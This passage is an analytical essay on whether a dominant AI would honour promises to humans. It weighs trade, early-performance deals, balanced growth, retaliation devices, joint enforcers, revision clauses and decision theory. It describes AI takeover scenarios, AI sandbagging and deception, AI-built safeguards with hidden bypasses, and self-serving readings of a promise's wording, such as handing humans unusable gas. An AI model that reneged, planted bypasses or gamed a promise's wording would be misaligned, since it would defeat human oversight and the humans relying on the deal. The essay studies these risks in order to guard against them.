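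| Value of a chip-hour | Cost if the AI does the job | Cost of supporting a human who does it |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $101 | $20 |
| $10 | $11 | $20 |

If a chip-hour is worth $100, the AI gains by hiring a human, even at a good wage. If a chip-hour is worth $10, the AI would still pay up to $11 for the job, so human work has some value, but the pay wouldn't cover the $20 it costs to live.

Humans who already owned land and power stations could live on those and take the $11 as extra income. Comparative advantage works this way between countries, because each keeps its own land whether or not it trades. But a dominant AI could take the $20 worth of energy that supports the human, spend $11 on doing the job itself and have $9 left over. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve.

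Salib and Goldstein are more hopeful about very powerful AIs, which might invent working fusion reactors and end the shortage of energy. But a powerful AI could also build more chip factories, which would make human work less valuable. The outcome depends on whether the shortage of energy or the shortage of chips lasts longer. If the AI ended both, it would have no reason to save its chips by hiring humans. Salib and Goldstein agree that an AI with no such constraints would not need to trade.

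The argument also assumes that without human workers, the AI would have to use its own scarce computing power to do their work. If a simple robot with cheap chips could maintain the servers, the AI would compare the cost of a human with the cost of that robot, and the value of its work on prime numbers would be irrelevant. Similarly, Alice wouldn't hire Betty if a $20 program could do her taxes.

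To help humans stay useful, Salib and Goldstein suggest laws to stop AIs from improving at the tasks humans do best, and investment in human abilities, perhaps through brain-computer interfaces. AIs might even fund some of that investment to get better workers. But a dominant AI could ignore the laws, and it would invest in humans only if that was cheaper than building machines.

### How large a promise trade could support

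The AIs that lose least by keeping a promise may also gain least from trade. For example, an AI that needs only a millionth of all resources has little use for human work once it has that much. The prime-number AI can always use more help, but every unit of resources it gives up means fewer primes.

Trade would also have to be worth a great deal to the AI to give it a reason to keep a large promise. If human work adds a millionth to what the AI could do with all the resources it can reach, the threat of losing that work would give it a reason to keep a promise of about a millionth of those resources.

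Human work would probably be worth most to the AI soon after it became dominant, when it still depended on factories, mines and power stations that humans ran. Terms that rely on trade are therefore more likely to hold if the AI has to meet its obligations during that period, in instalments that each require it to give up less than the value of the trade it still expects. Later, as its machines took over the work, it would have less to lose by withholding the remaining instalments or taking back what it had already handed over.

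## Arrangements that limit what the AI can take back

The terms discussed so far rely on what the AI wants or needs. Humans could instead try to raise p, the penalty for reneging, or get what they want early enough that the AI owes them little once it is dominant. Since humans cannot punish a dominant AI themselves, the penalty would have to come from mechanisms both sides set up earlier, or from other AIs.

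### Getting the work done first

*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes a deal in which the AI finishes its part before it could become dominant. A misaligned AI promises to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028. Humans pay it later if they can verify that it complied and that it would spend the payment acceptably. The AI acts first, so it has to trust humans to pay.

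Redwood Research uses a story about two misaligned models to illustrate what early work could achieve. CoCo-Q never attempts a takeover during its short deployment. Its successor, CoCo-R, can automate all AI research and development, and its deployment in December 2028 eventually leads to an AI takeover. Humans never learn that CoCo-Q is misaligned, so they are not careful enough with CoCo-R. They also get too little safety work out of CoCo-Q. Redwood Research thinks a deal with CoCo-Q could have prevented CoCo-R's deployment.

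This deal would help humans by making an AI takeover less likely, which can be worth much more than a promise from a dominant AI. Suppose CoCo-Q's evidence would cut the chance of a takeover from 30% to 20%. If humans get everything without a takeover and nothing after one, the evidence raises their expected share of the future from 70% to 80%. A promise by CoCo-R to leave them 10% would raise it by only 3 points, even if CoCo-R were certain to keep it, because the promise matters only if there is a takeover.

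If an AI points out a security hole or shows that it has been underperforming on purpose, humans can confirm this quickly. They might need years to judge its safety research, and they can confirm that it kept a promise not to attempt a takeover only after the danger has passed. Humans should therefore prefer deals that the AI can complete, and they can verify, within a short time. For example, a confession worth 10 points that they can check this week is better than research that would be worth 30 points if honest but that humans think is only 20% likely to be honest. The research has an expected value of 6 points, before counting the harm that relying on sabotaged research could do.

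Early performance requires a period when the AI is capable enough to have something to offer but too weak to take over. A sudden jump in capability might skip that period. The AI also can't deliver a share of the distant future early. Like the advance payments described earlier, early performance works best for things the AI can't take back, such as a warning that humans have already acted on.

### Growing in balanced steps

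Forethought suggests that great powers could enforce an agreement to share future resources by growing in proportion to each other. If one side grows too fast or tries to grab more than its share, the other retaliates. A single enormous promise becomes a long series of small ones. Forethought gives three conditions for this to work:

- Each side can observe the other's resources and strategic capabilities well enough.
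- Growth is balanced, so that no single breach can be decisive.
- Both sides are patient enough to care about future cooperation.

The SALT and START treaties on nuclear arsenals worked in roughly this way, with satellites and on-site inspections to verify compliance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also limited defences, so that each side remained vulnerable to the other. Forethought suggests that rivals in AI might similarly keep a way to disable each other's capabilities. A side would then need a much larger lead to gain from breaking the agreement.

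To see how small the steps have to be, suppose an AI with linear returns gets s points by keeping to the agreement. If it breaks the agreement, it has a probability q of winning everything, and otherwise retaliation leaves it with r points. It keeps to the agreement if

100q + (1 − q)r ≤ s.

If s is 50 and r is 20, q can be at most 37.5%. If s is 90, as in the running example, q can be as high as 87.5%, because the AI has less to gain and more to lose. But an AI with 90% of all resources might be almost certain to win. Balanced growth therefore suits a fairly even division of power. It could support a 90–10 division of resources only if humans kept far more than a tenth of the power.

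An AI's growth could be harder to observe than a missile stockpile, since a better algorithm may leave nothing for a satellite to photograph. Forethought warns that a state could build up the decisive technologies in secret. If a twofold lead would be decisive, an AI that secretly grew 5% a week faster than agreed would have that lead in about 14 weeks, so humans would have to notice and respond before then. At 5% a day, they would have about two weeks.

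An AI's good record in the early steps may be weak evidence of how it will behave later. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a survey from the Center on Long-Term Risk that deals mainly with commitments between AI systems, points out that if the stakes keep rising, most agents will prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they intend to do later. As the stakes rise, each side also expects fewer future dealings, because one might eliminate the other. A reader replied that the parties could use the early period to arrange for important outcomes to be settled by many small decisions instead of a few large ones.

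Balanced growth is meant to keep the AI from ever becoming dominant. If it fails, humans can no longer retaliate, so the arrangement no longer protects them.

### Devices that punish a breach automatically

Forethought also suggests that each side could hand decisions about retaliation to AI systems that would retaliate even when doing so no longer served any purpose. The Soviet "Dead Hand" system was a crude version, built to ensure nuclear retaliation with little human involvement. An AI version could match its response to the size of the breach. A party could also install a system that would damage that party if it broke the agreement, and let the other side inspect the system.

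Such a device increases p by the damage it would do multiplied by the chance that it would work. If an AI would save 10 points by reneging and has no other reason to keep its promise, the device must be able to do 10 points of damage if it is certain to work, or 20 if it has a 50% chance of working. Because the device is automatic, the two sides can't call it off after a breach, whereas they might call off a price war.

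But humans would have to be sure that a dominant AI couldn't remove the device before reneging, and verify that the device does what the AI claims. Forethought points out that this brings back the problem of observing the other side, now applied to the device.

*Commitment and credibility* notes that a simple device is easier for outsiders to understand, but can't express most of the agreements people would want. A tripwire can detect a missile launch. It can't easily judge whether an AI has honoured a promise to let humans use a tenth of all resources as they like. Simple devices also make mistakes, and unforeseen details such as unusual weather have brought nuclear forces close to launching by accident. Anything able to do serious damage to a dominant AI would probably hurt humans too, so they would share the cost of a false alarm. (Nor can a device deter anyone who has not heard of it.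 As *Commitment and credibility* remarks, the Soviet Union hardly mentioned its system to outsiders.)

### An enforcer that both sides build

A promise whose terms require judgement needs an enforcer that can interpret them. Forethought imagines the United States and China creating an impartial military, run by AI systems bound to enforce their agreement. States have never managed to set up a world police force, partly because any enforcer strong enough to be credible would give enormous power to whoever captured it. Forethought thinks the risk of capture might matter less with an AI enforcer, because the two sides would design its motivations together and could in principle make them tamper-proof and easy to verify.

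An enforcer of this kind could last a very long time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that institutions based on advanced AI could competently pursue a wide variety of fixed goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This durability would be a disaster if the enforcer's builders had given it the wrong goal.

An enforcer that could hold a superintelligence to an agreement would itself be a dominant AI, so humans would still have to trust an AI they couldn't punish. They might have more reason to trust one built only to enforce the agreement than one with plans of its own.

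*Commitment and credibility* considers a more modest arrangement, an arbitrator that checks whether an AI means to keep its commitments but does not punish anyone. If several AIs of similar ability build it together, each can be fairly confident that no other has secretly biased it. The arbitrator would have to stay far more capable than the AIs it examines. Nobody knows how much more capable, but humans, with about 86 billion neurons, still mostly fail to understand how a worm with 302 neurons works. The AIs would also have to supply the resources for the arbitrator's growth, which might exceed what they gained from being able to trust each other.

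In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that superintelligences could make binding deals with each other. Two of them could jointly supervise the construction of a third that both trusted, then hand power to it in small steps until it could carry out their deal.

The small steps limit what the two would lose if the third turned out to be faulty, but only until it had more power than both of them together. It could then take the rest. If it meant to cheat, it would have good reason to behave well until that point, so the two could not rely on its good behaviour and would have to understand its design before they started.

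Yudkowsky and Soares think this requirement excludes humans. They argue in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* (If Anyone Builds It) that humans probably couldn't propose a trustworthy mind design themselves or tell which proposals would cheat them. An AI could invite humans to supervise the work as equals, but they would be approving a design they couldn't understand. Another AI could check the design for them, but it would have to be both trustworthy and able to judge a superintelligence's work, and humans who already had such an AI would have less need for the deal.

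Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, sees similar difficulties even between AIs. He warns that one party might secretly build a weakness into a jointly designed enforcer, which he calls a "treaty bot", or that a less sophisticated party might be unable to inspect it properly. If he is right, weaker AIs would have a milder version of the problem humans face, and would share their interest in designs that are easy to check.

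### Merging gradually

Forethought's last suggestion for rival powers is to merge some of their functions so that each relies on the other. Members of the European Union did this with trade policy, competition rules, freedom of movement and, in many cases, their currency. One explicit aim was to make conflict less thinkable. Goldstein and Salib have suggested that major powers could develop frontier AI jointly instead of racing each other.

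Humans and an AI could agree to run chip factories, power grids and courts together. The AI would then lose more by breaking a promise, because it would lose whatever it couldn't run alone. If it would lose 12 points by replacing the shared functions and 10 by keeping the promise, it would keep the promise. If better robots later reduced the loss from replacing those functions to 8, it would break the promise.

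Merging therefore works only while both sides depend on it. The European states remained broadly comparable, and none could easily replace the others. An AI might become able to run a joint power grid without humans long before humans could run it without the AI. In that case, only the humans would have given up their independence. They might do better to share functions that the AI would find hard to replace, while keeping the ability to run essential services themselves.

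### Whether several AIs would hold one another to their terms

An AI that no human institution can punish may still be at risk from other AIs. The economist Robin Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) compares planning for a later era of very capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they care mainly that the locals respect their property. Hanson argues that humans could live comfortably on their savings if robots use the same law to keep the peace among themselves as they use with humans.

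Assadi explains why AIs might want to keep that law. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it and easily win any war that followed. He thinks they don't mainly because nobody else's property would then be safe, and the economy would collapse. Similarly, if AIs robbed humans, each AI would have to worry that it might be robbed next. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's argument, this one doesn't require humans to have anything to sell. Assadi repeats it in a later interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), saying that AIs would not steal from humans because theft would undermine a property system that is very valuable to the AIs themselves.

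The fear of being next doesn't have to be very strong. Suppose ten AIs each own 9% of all resources and humans own 10%. If the AIs seize the human share and divide it equally, each will own 10%. Let x be the added chance that an AI later loses everything because of the precedent. With linear returns, it gains by joining in only if

10(1 − x) > 9,

so any x above 10% is enough to deter it. If humans owned 1% instead, each AI would start with 9.9%, and any x above 1% would be enough. The smaller the human share, the less the AIs need to fear the precedent.

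This argument applies better to property that humans already hold than to an old promise of 10%. AIs might treat a broken promise as a private quarrel, but they would all be concerned by a change to the register that also records their own holdings. Humans could therefore ask for title to their share at the start, in the same register and under the same rules as everyone else.

*If Anyone Builds It* replies that AIs could respect each other's property and still take everything from humans. People who see a farmer take eggs from his hen don't conclude that he will rob his neighbours. AIs might also be able to inspect one another's minds, or redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy. They would then not need to predict how an AI would treat its equals from the fact that it robbed humans, and x would be close to zero.

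History shows that the law can protect one group's rights while denying another's for a long time. For generations, American law protected white people's property while treating enslaved black people as property, and white owners did not feel that this put their own rights in danger.

Assadi considers whether AIs would limit property rights to themselves, or to those with superhuman skill at coordinating. He thinks AIs are less likely to divide cleanly from humans if many kinds of AI develop gradually and work alongside humans in organisations. He also doubts that AIs could read each other's minds well enough to solve their coordination problems, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves. *Commitment and credibility* agrees that early AI systems might be bad at making credible commitments to each other, perhaps even worse than humans, who evolved to cooperate, but adds that later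 systems might redesign themselves to be easier to read. In that case, humans would be safest in the early years and would lose their protection as AIs learned to trust each other directly.

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if a single AI quickly outgrows everyone else, because it would have nobody left to frighten. In the essay, last edited in January 2026, he put the chance of an explosive improvement in AI software at 5–10%. His argument carries less weight for readers who think this is much more likely.

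He also argues that conquerors have rarely taken everything. The Mongols didn't, and some Indian royal houses that predated British rule kept their lands until 1948. He considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which total expropriation benefited the colonisers. The technological gap there was extreme, and settlers found no authorities to negotiate with. By contrast, he thinks Andrew Jackson's removal of the Cherokees hurt the United States, because other tribes then found it harder to take American offers seriously and the Indian Wars got worse. This suggests that breaking a treaty can backfire if others are watching and can still resist. But partial expropriation was common, and an AI can break its promise without taking everything.

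Humans could try to put their share and the AIs' shares in a single treaty, under which breaking any part would cancel the whole. An AI that cheated only the humans would then risk its own share. But the AIs could all gain by agreeing to a new treaty that was the same except that it left humans out. The original treaty is therefore not renegotiation-proof among the AIs, who wouldn't need human consent to replace it.

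The treaty would be safer if some of the AIs cared about humans or about keeping their word. A few such AIs could be enough if the others needed their consent, or if the others would lose more by fighting them than they would gain by taking the human share. Different values alone would not be enough, because an AI that wants paperclips and one that wants prime numbers would both want the resources that humans own.

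### Whether a safeguard can bind the AI that designed it

*If Anyone Builds It* raises an objection that applies to most of these arrangements. If a young AI offered to help humans build safeguards before they accepted its deal, they couldn't tell whether those safeguards were robust. An AI clever enough to design a robust safeguard is also clever enough to design one that it can easily bypass later. Humans would have the same problem with any checking tools the AI supplied.

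Mathematical proof does not obviously solve this. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that some people propose running an AI through a theorem prover, but says there is no known theorem that could be proved about an AI acting in an unknown environment and would also mean that the AI will be good for everyone. *Commitment and credibility* adds that even if an AI became transparent, inspectors would struggle to rule out that it had already changed something relevant in the world.

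The objection is strongest when humans can't check a design without being able to produce it themselves. In some fields, checking an answer is far easier than finding it. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can be extremely hard, but anyone with a computer can multiply them to confirm the answer. If humans could check a safeguard's design this way, an AI could help with it without humans having to trust the AI. But nobody knows how to check in this way that an enforcer will still hold a superintelligence to its terms in a thousand years.

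Humans could also refuse the AI's help and build the safeguard themselves, or give the work to several AIs with conflicting interests. A safeguard built by humans would contain no flaws planted by the AI, but it might not be strong enough to restrain the AI later. Rival AIs might expose flaws planted by the others, unless they would all benefit from the same flaw.

Forethought is "more hopeful than not" that great powers could enforce a deal to share resources, perhaps by combining several mechanisms. That view is about states that can inspect each other on roughly equal terms, so it applies poorly to humans facing a superintelligence.

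Still, a safeguard can help even if the AI is able to bypass it. If the AI would lose 3 points by bypassing it, the safeguard adds 3 to p. That isn't enough to secure a promise of 10% alone, but it could secure one of 3%, or make up the difference when the loss of trade and a dislike of breaking promises together fall slightly short. This benefit may shrink as the AI becomes more capable and finds ways to bypass the safeguard at a smaller loss. Early performance avoids this problem because once humans have checked the AI's evidence and acted on it, no later obligation needs enforcing.

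## Revision clauses and who interprets them

Terms that fall due long after signing can also fail because the people who wrote them knew too little. Suppose an agreement obliges the AI to keep a tenth of the world's chip factories running for human use. If nobody uses that kind of chip a century later, the AI wastes energy on the factories and humans get nothing they want. A term can also become dangerous, for example if it guarantees humans a material that later turns out to be usable in a terrible weapon.

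The parties need a rule for changing the terms later because they can't foresee every discovery and write each revision into the original agreement, as the renegotiation-proofness principle assumes they can. Mutual consent is the obvious rule, but it gives humans little protection from a dominant AI. Letting either side revise the terms alone would be worse, because the AI could use that power to leave the agreement. The parties could instead agree on a fixed term followed by new talks, a clause that voids ill-conceived deals, a cap on how much each party commits, or general principles in place of detailed terms.

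### A fixed term followed by new talks

Forethought suggests that rival powers could start with a deal about the resources likely to be useful within, say, 20 years, and commit to negotiating again near the end of that period. This limits the damage from a bad deal, and it suits parties who don't know how their own values will develop or don't fully trust the AI advice they are getting.

One danger is that the new terms will reflect the new balance of power. The AI in the earlier example would keep a promise of 9% because it would otherwise lose 4 points of trade and it values keeping its word at 5 points. Once the agreement's term ends, it can stop without breaking its word, so the 5 points no longer count and humans can hope for at most 4%.

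Forethought also warns that both sides may race to be strong when the term ends, and that the original deal might then unravel. Suppose each side has 50 units, and at expiry they will divide whatever is left in proportion to their strength. Either side can use up 10 units on a build-up, which gives it 65% of the total if the other side does nothing. Each side's own payoff is then:

| | The other side builds up | The other side doesn't |
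|---|---|---|
| **Builds up** | 40 | 58.5 |
| **Doesn't build up** | 31.5 | 50 |

Each does better by building up, whatever the other does, so both end up with 40 instead of 50.

Forethought cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years. The signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctic resources would turn out to be, and the review arguably made the treaty feasible. But the treaty has no expiry date. Its text, which Germany's environment agency reproduces in Umweltbundesamt's *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), sets out this procedure:

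1. The states entitled to attend the treaty's regular meetings can change it at any time if they all agree.
2. Once 30 years have passed since it came into force in 1961, any one of those states can call a review conference.
3. A majority at the conference can approve a change, but the change takes effect only after all of those states have ratified it.
4. If they haven't done so within two years, any party can give notice that it is leaving, and it leaves two years later.

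A state that wants to leave by this route needs a majority to approve some change first, and must then wait at least four years. If the conference approves nothing, the old terms continue.

This reduces both dangers. A state that has grown stronger gains little by waiting for the review, because the old terms stay in force if talks fail. The treaty also removes one reward for racing, since nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can support a claim to Antarctic territory. An agreement with an AI could similarly fix each side's share regardless of what either side gained in the meantime.

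People often mistake a review date for an expiry date. From 2048, a state can request a review of the ban on mining in Antarctica, but some assume the ban ends that year, according to Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*. Before then, only a unanimous decision can lift the ban. Even after a review, a change needs a majority that includes three-quarters of a specified group of states, under the rule in Biodiversity Center of Japan's *Article 25*.

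An AI's promise is safer with a review clause than with a fixed term. A review clause sets no date after which an AI that dislikes breaking its word can stop doing what it promised, as it could when a fixed term ends.

### When circumstances change

Treaty law also provides an exit that the parties didn't write themselves. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state end or leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. The conditions are narrow, because an unlimited right to leave would make every treaty optional. The parties must not have foreseen the change. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis for their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. A state also can't rely on a change that its own breach caused.

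International law sometimes lets a state leave a treaty because circumstances have fundamentally changed. *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*, a note from the organisation behind the Energy Charter Treaty on energy investment, describes this rule as well established but available only in exceptional circumstances. In 1997, the International Court of Justice refused to let Hungary use it to abandon a joint dam project on the Danube. Hungary had cited the political changes since the end of communism and new knowledge about the environment.

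An AI would fail this test if it argued that becoming dominant had cancelled its promise. Both sides foresaw that it might become dominant, which is why humans asked for the promise. Its new power also doesn't change the share it promised to leave humans, which is still a tenth. The AI would have a better case if leaving humans that share turned out to endanger both sides in a way nobody had foreseen.

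Even a narrow exit clause needs someone to decide whether a party qualifies to use it. Under the Antarctic Treaty, a dispute over interpretation goes to the International Court of Justice only if every party to the dispute consents. Under a similar rule, a dominant AI could keep a dispute out of court by withholding its consent.

### Voiding a deal that was a mistake

The parties could agree to void their deal if a future AI model they all accept finds that it was poorly conceived. Courts already release people from contracts because of duress, mistake or grossly unfair terms, but not for poor judgement alone. Forethought thinks that deals about future resources could have much broader protection, because society may become wiser and AI could help judges. It leaves open who would decide, and how they would distinguish a mistake at signing from regret at the outcome.

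One way to tell a mistake from bad luck is to judge the deal only by what the parties could have known when they signed. Suppose humans freed an AI in return for 10% because they believed a reckless rival was about to build a deadly superintelligence. They made a mistake if a report in their own files showed that the rival had already given up, but they were unlucky if the rival's data centre burned down a week after they signed.

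By this standard, the AI in the running example has no case, even if it says it was too young to understand what it was giving up, like the children whom the law stops from taking on debt. Whatever it later came to want, the 90% it gets with the deal would let it achieve more of that than the 5% it expected without one. It might also wish it had offered only 1%. The clause could exclude that complaint by applying only if a party's prospects at signing were worse with the deal than without it.

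A more basic flaw of voiding is that if humans perform first, the only obligation left to cancel is the AI's, so they would lose the 10% as well. The remedy for a mistake should then be to adjust what the AI owes.

Choosing a judge is also difficult. For wagers on moral questions, Forethought suggests that the parties agree in advance on the wording of the question, the date, and tests of fairness and rigour that the judging model must pass. A model that humans tested before freeing the AI might lack the later knowledge that made a revision necessary. A model trained after the AI was freed might have that knowledge, but a dominant AI could have controlled its training.

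### A cap on what anyone commits

A cap limits the damage from a bad deal without anyone having to judge whether the deal was wise. Forethought's example is a rule that nobody can stake more than 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. An AI that promised 10% would comply. But humans who free an AI may be staking everything, so the cap would forbid the deal in the running example. That could be the right result unless their prospects without the deal were dismal.

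A cap on sales could also protect the human share after the AI has handed it over. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave all citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about stock markets, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A few insiders became extremely rich. A dominant AI could similarly buy back the humans' 10% for some medicine and entertainment, without breaking its promise. If people could sell at most a tenth of what they received, humans would keep at least 9 of their 10 percentage points.

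### General principles and detailed terms

Detailed terms leave less to argue about at first, but they can miss things that don't exist yet. Canfil (2026), in *Convergent Flexibility*, distinguishes general wording, which covers a broad category, from vague wording, which has unclear limits. A park's 1885 ban on "horse-drawn carriages" would not have covered the first car a year later. A ban on "vehicles" would have, while a ban on "unsuitable traffic" would have left people arguing over whether it did.

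Canfil tested this on 450 advanced law students and lawyers, who advised on whether an imaginary treaty restricted a new satellite. Some read detailed terms, while others read terms that were partly general and partly vague. Those who read the detailed terms tended to advise that the treaty restricted a satellite that resembled earlier ones but not one with an unfamiliar kind of orbit. Those who read the looser terms tended to advise that it restricted both.

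Some participants advised a neutral registration office, and others advised the government that had invented the satellite and badly wanted to launch it. The two groups reached similar conclusions, but those advising the government relied more on its need to stay credible and less on the plain meaning of the text. The similarity is therefore less reassuring for an agreement with a dominant AI, because losing credibility may not hurt it.

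Canfil also compares two treaties on chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 runs to more than 200 pages and lists substances by their chemical structure. The Soviet Union had kept its novichok nerve agents secret during the negotiations, and they were missing from the list. After an attack with novichok in Britain in 2018, governments took more than two years to extend the list. Two months after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian dissident Alexei Navalny with a version that was still not on the list. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 has fewer than 350 words and no such list, and 40 years later governments read it as covering new kinds of tear gas.

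The Chemical Weapons Convention's general definition of a chemical weapon covers unlisted poisons unless they are for permitted purposes, so Canfil overstates the gap in concluding that novichok escaped the Convention on a technicality. A general rule with a detailed list under it may also be the best model for an agreement with an AI, because the list settles ordinary cases and the general rule covers whatever the list missed.

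### A clause for the 10% share

Suppose the AI in the running example promises to "leave humans a tenth of all resources". A revision clause for that promise might look like this:

| | Terms |
|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Humans can use their share for ends they choose. |
| **What may change** | Which resources humans get, where and when. The tenth itself can change only to correct a mistake that was visible at signing. |
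| **On what evidence** | A discovery that neither side foresaw, that humans can check, and that makes the present arrangement useless or dangerous. The AI's rise to dominance doesn't count, and neither does a better use for the resources. |
| **Who decides** | The AI and a human council set up before the AI is free, by agreement. If they disagree, arbiters that both sides tested before signing. |
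| **If nobody decides** | The old terms continue. |

This clause would let the AI replace the useless chip factories with something humans want, but not cut the share to 1% because it had thought of a better use for the other 9%.

The hardest cases would involve danger. If the AI claimed that humans could accidentally destroy everything with some of their resources, humans might be unable to check the claim. The arbiters could restrict that use, or exchange those resources for others of equal value, without reducing the humans' share.

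### Keeping the wording and defeating the purpose

An AI that interpreted the promise by itself could keep to its wording and still leave humans with almost nothing:

- It could count only the resources that anyone controlled on the day of signing. If the total later grew a millionfold, the human tenth would shrink to a ten-millionth.
- It could hand over a tenth of all matter as thin gas between the galaxies, where humans could never use it.
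- It could create a billion people who wanted whatever it wanted, and give the share to them.

*Treaty-Following AI*, which proposes AI agents that refuse to violate a chosen treaty, anticipates a similar problem. Such agents might favour the state they work for by assuming possible but very unlikely facts. The paper considers arbitration bodies and special rules of interpretation, and suggests that states could test the agents until they agree the agents' readings are acceptable. Humans could likewise put hundreds of invented cases to an AI before freeing it, and write the agreed answers into the contract. The AI might not mean its answers, but it would find it harder to claim later that the wording allowed something else.

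How much protection this gives depends on what the AI dislikes about breaking its word. Suppose the AI that would keep a promise of 9% finds a self-serving interpretation that would save it 8 of the 9 points, but humans would respond by ending trade worth 4 points to it. If it objects only to violating the wording, it adopts the interpretation, because it saves 8 points and loses 4. If it objects just as much to defeating the purpose, that objection adds 5 points to the loss, for a total of 9, so it hands over the full share.

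Arbiters can't force a dominant AI to comply unless they also control a jointly built enforcer. But if the AI wants to keep its word and tends to interpret it in its own favour, their ruling could show it that acting on its interpretation breaks the agreement. Its dislike of breaking its word would then fully affect its decision. An AI that cared about neither the agreement's wording nor its purpose would have no reason to listen to them.

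## Would a rational winner pay anyway?

The keeping condition leaves out the 85 points the AI gained from being freed. Some philosophers and AI researchers think this is the wrong way to decide. They argue that an agent that would gladly have bound itself beforehand should afterwards act as though it had. A dominant AI that reasoned this way might give a tenth of everything to people who could neither help nor hurt it, even if it placed no value on keeping its word.

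### The hitchhiker in the city

The usual test case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) adds specific numbers. A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a lift to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't make her pay once they arrive, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000.

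A traveller who would pay gets the lift 99% of the time. Her expected loss is about $11,000, nearly all of it from the 1% chance that the driver misjudges her. A traveller who would not pay stays in the desert 99% of the time, for an expected loss of $990,000. It is therefore better to be someone who would pay. But a traveller who has reached the city is already safe, so paying only makes her $1,000 poorer.

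The driver in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a page on the LessWrong forum, simply doesn't want the bother of taking a passenger to small claims court. Humans deciding whether to free an AI are in the driver's position. Freeing the AI is like giving the lift, the promised tenth is like the fare, and a dominant AI is like a passenger who has already reached the city.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* retells David Hume's example of a similar problem between two farmers. One farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. If the neighbour helped today, the first farmer would have no selfish reason to return the help tomorrow. Both know this, so neither helps, and both lose their harvests.

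### What the theories recommend

Causal decision theory tells an agent to choose the act with the best effects. In Yudkowsky and Soares's notation, it picks the act a that maximises

E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x).

Here V is the value of the outcome and x is what the agent has observed. The "do" means that the agent imagines changing its act and everything the act causes, while leaving the rest of the world as it is. Once the traveller is in the city, paying has no effect on her safety, so she keeps the money. In the desert she can foresee this, so she can't honestly say that she will pay, and the driver leaves without her. She would also keep the money if she followed evidential decision theory, which means picking the act that would be the best news. She already knows she is safe, so the only thing she would learn from paying is that she was $1,000 poorer.

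A follower of causal decision theory would sign an enforceable contract in the desert, because signing would cause the rescue. The theory leads to trouble only when she cannot bind herself to pay.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever serves it best at the time, while a constrained maximiser keeps mutually beneficial agreements with others who share its disposition. If people can read each other's dispositions, constrained maximisers get offers that straightforward maximisers don't. Gauthier therefore thinks it is rational to become a constrained maximiser and to act as one afterwards. But his constrained maximiser cooperates only in arrangements that are nearly optimal and fair, and an AI that made its promise under threat of shutdown might say the terms were never fair.

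Edward McClennen reached a similar conclusion by thinking about plans. The hitchhiker has what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls a dynamic choice problem, in which each choice in a series seems to serve the agent well but the series as a whole does not. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want later and plans around it. She foresees that she won't pay, so she rules out the plan of taking the lift and paying. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out because she adopted it, so she pays, even if she would choose differently when looking at the last step alone. McClennen defends resolute choice partly because resolute people do better by their own standards, without using resources to bind themselves in advance.

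Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, in which an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best result. They compare an agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one correctly gives 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, the other will too, although neither affects the other. The driver doesn't have to reason the way the traveller does. According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), a predictor's forecast and an agent's act are correlated if the forecast is based on an analysis of how the agent decides.

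The agent now maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)),

where P is its beliefs and G is its picture of what depends on what. It imagines changing the output of its decision procedure, along with everything that depends on that output, including other people's predictions of it. When the traveller imagines refusing to pay, she also imagines the driver foreseeing the refusal and leaving her to die. Losing $1,000 is better than that, so she pays, even though she can see that she is in the city.

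An agent following updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, would also pay. The agent chooses a policy that covers every situation it might find itself in, and judges the policy by the beliefs it held before observing anything. By those beliefs, "pay if I reach the city" is the best policy.

### The objection that paying is irrational

Causal decision theorists accept that people who would pay do better, but they reply that some situations reward irrationality. Once the traveller is in the city, the driver's prediction is in the past, and whatever it was, she is $1,000 richer if she keeps the money. Someone could rig a situation to favour any rule. For example, a predictor could reward people who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet, but that wouldn't make it rational to choose that way.

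Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this driver doesn't reward any particular way of thinking, since she helps anyone who will pay, whatever their reasons. They add that everyone should be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter followed functional decision theory, and that it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory from their children. This is a good argument for wanting to be someone who pays, but it is less persuasive as an argument that paying is rational once the traveller is safe. A causal decision theorist can agree about the daughter and still think that the daughter wastes $1,000 by paying.

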